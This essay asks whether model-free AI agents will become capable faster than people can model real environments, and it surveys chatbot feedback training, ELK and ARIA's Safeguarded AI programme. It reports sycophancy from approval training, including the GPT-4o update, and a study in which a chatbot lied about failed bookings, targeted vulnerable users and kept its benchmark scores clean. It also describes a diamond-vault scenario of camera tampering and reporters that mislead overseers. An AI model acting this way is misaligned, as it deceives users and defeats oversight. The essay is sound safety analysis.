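# Whether model-free AI agents will outpace our ability to model the real world

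## What model-free agents and world models are, and the claim at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. A model-based agent learns how its environment behaves and uses that knowledge to work out what to do, while a model-free agent learns what to do without learning how the environment behaves. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* already described the choice between the two approaches as a matter of debate.

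Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *General agents contain world models*, a Google DeepMind paper, that one may reasonably expect model-free agents to become capable faster than people can learn accurate models of complex real environments. This would raise a safety concern, because people would struggle to audit or correct agents that work well in environments nobody can predict.

### A robot and a sticking door

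A delivery robot carrying a parcel reaches a door, and the recipient is on the other side. The door sticks. Each push takes a minute and opens it half the time. The robot can also go round through the next wing, which takes four minutes and always works.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here "in front of the door with the parcel" or "parcel delivered". Pushing and going round are the *actions*. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to what happens, such as 10 points for a delivery and minus 1 for every minute spent. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action from what it has observed, such as "push until the door opens". The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. In this example, a push leads to "delivered" with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing, while going round leads to "delivered"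 with probability 1.

The robot starts out with none of these probabilities, and it may never need them. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional part of a reinforcement learning system. Under Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the robot keeps one number for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total reward to come. After every attempt it adjusts that number:

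$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose all the numbers start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first push opens the door and earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the number for pushing moves halfway to 9 and becomes 4.5. On the next delivery the door sticks. The robot loses a point and is still at the door, where its best option is worth 4.5, so the number moves halfway towards 3.5 and becomes 4. Over many deliveries, with a shrinking step size, pushing settles at 8 (ten points, minus one for each of the two minutes it takes on average) and going round at 6. The robot therefore learns to push without storing how often the door sticks.

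A model-based robot instead counts how often pushing works. After twenty pushes and ten openings, it estimates the probability of an opening at 0.5. It then plans as if that estimate were exact, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the usual procedure. At that probability an opening takes two pushes on average, so the robot pushes because it expects 8 points from pushing and 6 from the alternative.

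The two robots behave differently when damp weather swells the door and only one push in five opens it. Pushing now takes five minutes on average and is worth 5, less than the 6 for going round. A caretaker can enter 0.2 in the model-based robot's table, and the robot will go round on its next delivery. The model-free robot has no such entry, so it has to keep pushing at the swollen door until its number for pushing drops below 6. The model-based robot can also use its table for other errands through the same door without new trials, an advantage that Chen and colleagues stress. And a person can check an entry such as 0.5 by pushing the door a few times.

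Model-free methods can save memory by doing without the transition table. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, Q-learning stores 5,000 numbers, while the full table has 5 million. For some environments, nobody knows how to build the table. But model-free methods don't generally need less data. Chen and colleagues report that in environments with finitely many states and actions, model-based methods reach the best possible data efficiency, while standard Q-learning falls short of it in some regimes. This is limited evidence against the claim that model-free agents will outpace our models, because the results concern environments small enough to write down as a table, which excludes places like hospitals.

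### Three things people might learn

A world model is anything that approximates the transition function well enough to predict the results of actions. Richens and colleagues formally define it as an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that lies within some error $\epsilon$ of the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. The definition does not specify what form the estimate takes or who has it, and both matter a great deal for the claim.

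A *written model* has parts that people can read and check, such as equations or program rules. One example is the rule "A push opens the door with probability 0.5, or 0.2 in damp weather."

A *learned simulator* is a trained network that predicts consequences when someone queries it, though nobody can read its workings. The robot's owners might train one on a year of corridor video, then ask it what will happen if the robot pushes the door now. They could compare the forecast with what the door actually does, but they couldn't look up the reason for the forecast.

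An *implicit world model* is knowledge of the environment's dynamics inside an agent that was neither given a world model nor asked to learn one. The Q-learning robot has a trace of one. Once its number for pushing has settled at 8, anyone who knows the reward rule can solve 10 − 1/*p* = 8 to recover the probability *p* = 0.5, even though the robot never stored *p* itself.

These vary widely in how useful they are for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks approaches by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. Level 0, the lowest, has no explicit world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical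 law.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and accepts only written models. Worden compares a neural network's billions of connection weights to a huge table of unknown origin, in which a multiplication program looks up its answers. If the program passes 120 tests, they show only that those 120 answers are right, because nothing connects one entry with the next. The same conclusion holds for a neural network only if its weights have no simpler structure for anyone to find, and an analogy can't settle that. Worden also wants the model to cover people and society, since much of the harm an AI system might do is social. Written models look least attainable there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it dubious that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

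Whether people can learn a world model in time depends on the kind of model. For written models of complicated places, the answer is plausibly no. For learned simulators, the question is open, and the answer depends on data and testing. An implicit world model can't fall behind the agent because it is part of the agent, and Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently general agents must have one. But people may not be able to extract it and check it.

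### The argument in premises

Richens and colleagues make their case in one paragraph on safety, and a neighbouring passage on the limits of AI explains why real systems resist modelling. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Many proposals for making AI safe rely on a model that predicts how the agent and its environment will behave together.
2. Developers can train capable agents without building such a model.
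3. Real environments are hard to model accurately.
4. So an agent may become highly capable in an environment before people have an accurate model of it.
5. People then cannot foresee what the agent's actions will lead to, which makes the agent hard to audit and correct.

The claim that safety proposals rely on models is easy to accept. An inspector can check a rule about the robot's output, such as "Never push with more than 50 newtons", without knowing anything about the building. But "Never knock over a person behind the door" is a rule about outcomes, so the inspector needs a model of what pushing does to check it before the robot moves.

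Agents can be trained without a model, and Richens and colleagues cite several that handle a wide range of tasks. But trial and error takes many trials. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that trials in real environments may be hard to run and reset, and that there may be no accurate simulator to practise in. A team that trains its robot in an accurate simulator had a world model before it had a capable agent, which is the reverse of the order the argument needs. I expect the premise to hold best where real trials are easy to run.

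The claim that real environments are hard to model has the best support of the five. Richens and colleagues attribute the difficulty to openness, complexity, unpredictability, confounding, limited data and the large number of variables, and even the corridor has most of these. People prop the door open or leave boxes behind it. The robot's camera can't detect damp in the wood. If the robot has only run at night, with the heating off, its records don't show what would happen if it pushed a door by day. Twenty doors, each free or stuck, have 2²⁰ possible combined states, just over a million. The events that matter most may also be missing from the data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a training set.

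The argument has a weak step: it infers that because the real world is hard to model, model-free agents will become capable in it before people can model it. Whatever makes an environment hard to model also makes it hard to act in. Richens and colleagues themselves say that training an agent that generalizes widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. The argument needs some reason why agents would get ahead of the people building models.

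One reason is that acting well can take less knowledge than forecasting well. With a four-minute detour, pushing is the better choice whenever the door opens more than one time in four. A robot that estimates the chance at 0.9 picks the right action but gives its supervisor a very poor forecast of delivery times. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to an older finding in model-based reinforcement learning that predictive accuracy often fails to track control performance, and that a model can support strong control even if it is accurate only where the task requires. The other reason is that an agent may hold its knowledge in a form people can't use. Both reasons also apply to model-based agents, since one that plans with a rough or unreadable model leaves its supervisor in much the same position. The claim therefore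 depends less on agents being model-free than it seems to.

The final step overstates things a little. People can sometimes bound what an agent will do without predicting it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, meaning that the model allows for a range of possible actions without assigning them probabilities. A model of the corridor can assume that someone might be behind the door at any time, and the inspector can then require the robot to push gently enough to hurt nobody. The drawback is that the robot will be slow even when nobody is there.

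Richens and colleagues cite two AI systems as evidence that the race is already under way. Both solve prediction tasks in domains people cannot yet model, but neither acts on an environment. The paper raises the worry in order to offer its theorem as a remedy, and it gives reasons for the worry without testing it.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

The idea that an agent can do without a model is much older than today's agents. From the late 1960s, robots such as Shakey at the research institute SRI and the Cart at Stanford sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, and planned a path through the model before moving. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the MIT roboticist Brooks (1991) wrote that these robots worked "excruciatingly slowly" and spent much of their computing time on perception and model-building. He concluded that "the world is its own best model" after building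 Allen, a robot that kept consulting its sensors instead. By his account, Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation.

Brooks held two of the premises above. He thought that complete internal models of the world were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. But he allowed partial models, and the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his reply to critics that a robot may contain them. His robots also did not learn in the sense used here, because his group designed their behaviours by hand and added them in layers.

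In the 1991 paper, Brooks observed that because many behaviours run at once, it is often hard to say which of them produced a particular series of actions. He made the point while comparing styles of robot design, but it also describes the auditing problem faced by someone who has to explain why a robot hit a visitor.

Richens and colleagues judge that later model-free agents have largely confirmed his view of what such agents can do. They add that there is growing evidence that these agents contain implicit world models, so an agent built without a world model may still have one.

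### What counts as a world model in 2026

Researchers who ask whether people can learn world models don't agree on what a world model is. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, calls the phrase one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" and sorts the systems by output. Renderers produce images, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. Most reinforcement learning researchers would call such a planner a policy, because it takes an observation and a goal and returns an action. Under this taxonomy, a model-free agent is a kind of world model, so the claim that model-free agents will outpace our ability to model the real world stops making sense.

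Other definitions are narrower. Yann LeCun wants a world model to let an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him as calling the term a coming buzzword. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that Li's scheme classifies outputs without defining the internal model. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, and puts understanding ahead of prediction. Gary Marcus, quoted by Worden, asks for persistent, updatable representations of particular things, closer to a physics engine.

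The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of a world model, and in November *WorldFoundry* (2026) still named the lack of a shared definition as a fundamental obstacle. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its images look and a reinforcement learning practitioner by whether it improves task performance, so progress in one sense can't be compared with progress in the other.

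Yu and colleagues distinguish a broad definition of "world model", which covers anything that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow one, which requires the model to answer what would happen if the agent took a given action. The safety claim needs the narrow definition. Under the broad one, the many existing video generators would easily refute the claim, even though the caretaker can't learn how often a door sticks from a lifelike clip of it swinging open.

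Researchers also disagree about what a world model should capture. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts models as mirrors of reality with models as maps for action, which keep only the differences that matter for a system's goals. If agents learn maps, even a perfect read-out of an agent's implicit world model may omit what its supervisors care about. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed has no need to distinguish a quiet push from one that wakes a patient.

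### Evidence for and against

Any test of the claim has to measure both how well the agent performs and how well the best available model predicts the effects of the agent's actions. A case supports the claim if the agent does well in a real environment but neither a written model nor a learned simulator would let the people responsible catch a bad action before the agent takes it. The support is stronger if the action led to harm that a decent model would have predicted.

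A case counts against the claim if the developers needed a good model to train the agent, if model-based agents do as well on the same data, or if someone extracts the agent's implicit world model and that model's forecasts prove accurate when tested. A model-free agent that wins at chess is weak evidence either way, because the rules of chess already gave people a complete written model of how the board changes.

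Evaluating the model is the harder part of the job. Yu and colleagues complain that papers often claim more for a world model than their tests can show. A simulator may predict well from real histories but become very inaccurate once it has to continue from its own predictions. It may also predict what usually happens and still be wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried. The failure most relevant to safety is *model exploitation*, in which a planner or optimizer finds policies whose results the world model overestimates. The policy it picks as best can then do worse in reality than one the model ranked lower. Suppose the robot has only ever pushed gently, and a simulator trained on its records wrongly predicts that ramming the door at full speed opens it every time with no downside. A program that searches the simulator for the best policy will recommend ramming. The simulator's average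 accuracy on gentle pushes could be excellent, and raising it further wouldn't remove the danger.

Safety also requires more than accurate predictions about the door. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a separate review, traces how errors in sensing, memory, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions even when a model predicts well. It also matters who can run the checks, because a simulator that only the manufacturer can query is of little help to the hospital that bought the robot.

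## Chatbots and recommenders trained on user reactions: why they were hard to audit and correct

The environment of a chatbot or video recommender is mostly the person using it. That person's beliefs, wishes and moods are part of the environment's state, and any answer or video may change them. Developers often train these systems on quick reactions such as clicks and thumbs-up ratings, and this training requires no model of how the outputs change people.

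To train a chatbot, developers usually start by training a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate an answer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model predicts only ratings, so it is not a world model, though it is easy to mistake for one. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister, the reward model predicts whether she will press thumbs-up, while a world model would predict whether she phones her sister afterwards and what she will believe about the quarrel next month.

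*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to its messages. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from a reward model trained to predict hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team then trained three chatbots to maximize helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight given to hearts. In a live test, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight, and the version with an aggressive weight received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

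The aggressive version also began ending conversations early, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. About 2.8% of its messages contained "bye", against 0.72% for the baseline. Han and colleagues found the changes in tone by running a sentiment classifier and reading samples, and they concede that this method doesn't scale and misses finer changes. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but they don't measure how the more cheerful tone affected people who came for support.

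### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a larger version of the problem with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

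OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

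The review before launch gave mixed evidence. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of the positive test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

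The A/B test was a weaker check than it seems because it measured, among other things, the thumbs-up ratings that training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on it.

By Sunday the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A transition function for users would describe how people change from one conversation to the next.

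OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase with volunteers and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Most of these changes improve how OpenAI tests outputs, but they don't give it a model of its users. OpenAI accepted that real-world use would keep revealing problems its tests had missed.

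### How training on approval goes wrong

A small gap in ratings is enough to make a chatbot more sycophantic. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's stated belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction in which training shifts the rate of agreement depends on the covariance of $A$ and $r$ in the original model's answers. For a yes-or-no quantity, that is

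$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)=p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{disagree}})$$

where $p$ is how often the original model agrees and the two averages are the scores of agreeing and disagreeing answers. Suppose a chatbot endorses users' mistaken beliefs 30% of the time, and those answers score 0.6 on average while corrections score 0.5. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021. It's positive, so training on this reward starts to push agreement up. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that stops the rise while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible.

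Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained a chatbot on approval to see how badly it could behave (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations. They used four settings: therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

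Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

The team also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding bad advice, since it seems unrealistic that every user would. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were the same as before training.

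The attempts at correction are the most worrying part of the study. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. The team then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

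No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. They saw the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by 2026 standards. So the results can't establish how often this happens in commercial products, but they do show that average scores can look fine while a minority of users gets dangerous advice.

### From a missing model to failed audits

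Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a companion chatbot will leave lonely users more isolated after three months. Leaving aside how a user's state shows in what they type, the probability of any particular course of events is a product over all the exchanges:

$$\prod_{t}\ \pi(a_t\mid o_t)\;P_{s_t s_{t+1}}(a_t)$$

The first factor is the policy, where $a_t$ is the chatbot's answer and $o_t$ is the conversation so far. The company can estimate it at any time by running the chatbot. The second factor is the transition function for the user's state, $s_t$. The company's only data on it are records of how people reacted to earlier chatbots, and most of those records end at the user's next click.

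To predict how a chatbot will affect its users, an auditor needs a model of those users as well as the chatbot's policy. With the policy alone, the auditor can't tell which of two chatbots will leave people better off in three months, and has to rely on something measurable today, usually user approval. But training has already raised approval by whatever means worked, whether or not they helped users.

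To correct a chatbot, its developer has to know which outcomes to penalise and which answers lead to them. Telling users "You were right to leave" may help one person and push another into a decision they will regret. A penalty on all agreement would make the chatbot worse for users who are right. The developer also has to predict what the chatbot will do after the penalty is added, as the booking experiment showed. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive doesn't need a model of users, but only because people had already identified agreement as the problem.

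The GPT-4o incident is weaker evidence for this mechanism than it seems. OpenAI could probably have found the sycophancy before launch by testing a few hundred prompts in which users say something false or reckless, without predicting how the replies would affect anyone. It knew of the risk but didn't test for it. A model of consequences matters more for harms that nobody has thought to test for.

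### Attempts to model the users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to fill the gap in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to forecast, before launch, how a new recommender would change what people like. They simulated users who drift towards liking whatever the feed rewards them for liking, and recorded 10,000 sequences of ten choices each. They trained a network on 7,500 of these sequences to infer users' preferences and predict how those preferences would change. Like a real platform, the network saw only which items users were offered and which they picked.

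The team also needed a standard for which changes are bad. If $x_t$ is the item a user picks and $u_t$ their current preferences, both written as lists of numbers, engagement is the product $u_t^{\top}x_t$, which is high when the item matches the preferences. The team scored the same item twice more, once by the preferences the user started with, $u_0$, and once by those they would have developed with a random feed, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$:

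$$\text{total}=u_t^{\top}x_t+u_0^{\top}x_t+(u_t^{\text{rnd}})^{\top}x_t$$

A recommender that changes people until they are easy to please scores well on the first term, engagement, and badly on the other two. Among recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, one that planned for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, while one that served only immediate tastes scored 5.71. The long-term planner's total score was lower, at 6.33 against 9.69.

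A real platform has to train and test inside the learned model, so the team tried that too:

| Recommender trained inside the learned model | True engagement | True total | Total predicted by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for engagement only | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Rewarded for the total | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a platform that relied on it would have picked the better one. But it predicted more than twice the true total for the recommender that manipulated its users. Anyone using such a model to decide whether a single recommender is safe on its own could be badly misled.

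Carroll and colleagues built their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed that the platform knows how preferences turn into choices. They expect real people to be more complicated. A random feed is also a debatable standard for which preference changes are natural. A recommender that leads someone to love jazz has changed that person, but most people wouldn't want to penalize it. People would still have to decide which changes to penalize, even with a perfect forecast of preferences.

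Researchers have since tried to put beliefs and wants directly into world models, though they had little earlier work to build on. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) described clear underinvestment in social world models compared with physical ones, and the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) made a similar criticism.

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, give the example of a woman whose mug someone moves to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet, while one that also tracks her beliefs predicts that she will go where she left it. The task in their tests is to pick which of six possible actions a person is most likely to take. In their system, a language model writes out the scene's physical facts and each person's beliefs, goals and feelings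 as structured text, then predicts what each action would lead to. On 448 constructed scenes, eight language models scored 63.3 out of 100 on average when they answered directly and 87.9 with the full system. Without the beliefs, goals and feelings, the system scored 75.8. People scored 98.5.

Direct answering is a weak baseline. The same models scored 77.9 when they reasoned six times and took a majority vote, so the gain over this stronger baseline is 10 points. Fei and Zhao also replaced the best model's predictions with correct answers at each stage to find the weakest one. Correcting the predicted effects of actions helped most, and those are the predictions an auditor most needs. People can read the system's descriptions of beliefs, but the rules for updating them are still inside a neural network.

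Progress on longer forecasts may matter more for auditing. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026) reports a gain of 39.3 percentage points in predicting long sequences with a system that models how past experience shapes a person's mental state. Even a large benchmark gain doesn't establish that a model can forecast how months of conversation with a particular chatbot will affect real people. To test that, someone would have to follow real users for months and compare what happens to them with the forecasts.

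### The diamond and the camera

An accurate model might still not help people if only the AI system can use the information in it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Given a possible plan, the system's learned predictor outputs what the vault's camera would show if the system carried it out. People judge the predicted footage, and the system picks a plan whose footage looks good to them. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

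To predict the footage after tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The natural fix is to train an add-on, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer and hope that its answers remain truthful in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues explain why this may fail. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both answer every simple case correctly, so the training data does not favour the honest one. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Their answers differ only when the footage fools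 people, which is when honesty matters most.

The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what really happened. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to.

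The vault's system is model-based and predicts the camera footage so well that it would pass a test of predictive accuracy, but its owners still couldn't tell whether they had been robbed. Chatbots trained on approval have a similar weakness, because a user's rating, like the footage, can look fine when something is wrong. In the booking experiment, the chatbot received an error message that the user couldn't see. The company could at least have read the tool's log in that case. No log records whether a user has come to depend on a chatbot, even if the chatbot's network has detected signs of it.

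### When monitoring and rollback are enough

OpenAI had no adequate model of its users, but it still noticed the problem and reversed the update within about five days. Monitoring and rollback don't require a forecast, because monitoring detects what has already happened and a rollback restores a policy whose record people know.

Meta's experience supports the reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved its social chatbots over 15 versions while treating engagement as a landscape where "the terrain is unknown". Meta compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but in the live test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Training had produced answers that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues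 now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign, and engagement grew again in later versions.

The method worked for Meta because the failure appeared within a week in a metric the company already tracked. OpenAI's problem was also obvious enough that people noticed it within days. Other harms are harder to catch this way.

Some harms are irreversible. The rollback restored the old model, but it could not undo the consequences for anyone who had quit a job or ended a relationship on the updated model's encouragement.

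Other harms are slow. A seven-day test can't detect a dependence that takes six months to develop. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the incident, so over six months a user would have talked to two or three versions. It would be hard to tell which one caused the harm or which one to restore.

Harm can also go unobserved. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-up to 5% of answers, and an update encourages the bad habits of 2% of users, who double their rate to 10%. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, which the company sees as a slight improvement. The damage happens outside the chat, where a relative is more likely to notice it than the company is. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update responded to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

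A company could look for slow harm without a model by keeping a random group of users on the old version for six months and asking both them and users of the new version how their lives are going. It would learn a good deal, but only after everyone else had used the new version for half a year.

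## Safeguarded AI: a programme to build the world model first

OpenAI and Meta learned how their chatbots affected people by releasing them, but an electricity company can't test a new controller by waiting to see whether it causes a blackout. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that people model the consequences first and let an AI system act only once they have a proof that its actions are acceptably safe in that model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed a programme to try this with £59 million. Partway through, ARIA dropped large parts of the plan, and its reasons bear on whether people can model an environment before capable agents arrive in it.

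### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines a world model with a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, such as a blackout risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per hour. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and returns a proof or a bound on the chance of failure.

Ordinary tests can't give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at Level 1 and strong guarantees starting at Level 8. A Level 8 verifier measures how much of the space of situations it has not yet covered. A Level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which holds if the world model is right.

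The framework doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself, which can be an unreadable network trained by trial and error. This makes the framework a possible answer to the worry about model-free agents. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a readable model of an environment may be easier to write than a readable account of the agent that has mastered it. This may not hold in every domain, according to the paper itself.

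*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding plan, turned the framework into a workflow called a *gatekeeper*. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit both. Other AI models would search for a proof that a particular policy meets the specification. A small, separately verified program would then check the proof, so it wouldn't matter how the AI had found it. If the proof failed, a backup policy with worse performance but stronger guarantees would take over. The specification could count only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, since power grids sometimes fail for other reasons.

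### A proof about two wind farms

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses power grids as its example. It was written after a blackout in Spain and Portugal led to at least eight deaths. Grid operators keep spare power plants running at part load in case supply suddenly drops, and balancing the British grid costs over £3 billion a year. A controller that estimated more accurately how close the grid was to failure could keep fewer of these plants running.

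Suppose a small grid depends on two wind farms, and an AI controller proposes switching off a spare gas plant for the next hour. A battery can cover the loss of one wind farm but not both. The specification allows a blackout risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour. The world model gives each wind farm a 1 in 1,000 chance of disconnecting during the hour and treats the two events as independent, so

$$P(\text{blackout}) = 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

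That is one in a million, ten times better than the specification requires. The verifier produces a proof, the checker accepts it, and the gatekeeper lets the controller switch off the gas plant.

But suppose both wind farms use the same electronics, which disconnect them when the voltage dips sharply, and a dip that hits both comes about once in 10,000 hours. The real risk is then about 1 in 10,000, ten times what the specification allows. Every step of the proof is still correct, so checking it again won't reveal the mistake, which is the world model's assumption that the farms fail independently. Dalrymple acknowledges that the guarantee holds only where the real setting is consistent with the mathematical model.

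Even a rare error weakens a guarantee over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With hourly steps and an $\epsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The grid may well do better, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a blackout, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

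### What ARIA planned and what it cancelled

The 2024 plan had three strands. The first was to build the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second was to train AI models to help with the modelling and proving, and to produce policies that a verifier could check. The third was to apply the results to real systems, aiming to beat existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials.

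Dalrymple planned to fund theoretical work first, then applications, then machine learning. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine British teams had funding to work on applications. In June, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), ARIA was offering £18 million to one founding team to lead the machine-learning work.

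ARIA stopped that competition before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past twelve months had been more capable than expected. Many of the skills the team was supposed to develop now looked likely to "come online soon by default", and Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody. ARIA ended the competition after the chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

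In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next round of physical applications, though existing projects will run to their planned end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a reason that has little to do with modelling. The applications were meant to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. This plan assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models from general release, and ARIA concluded from events that the assumption was wrong.

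Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million to the tools, which are now meant for large groups of AI agents as well as people. Cybersecurity became the first application. Eight projects share £22 million, and their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027.

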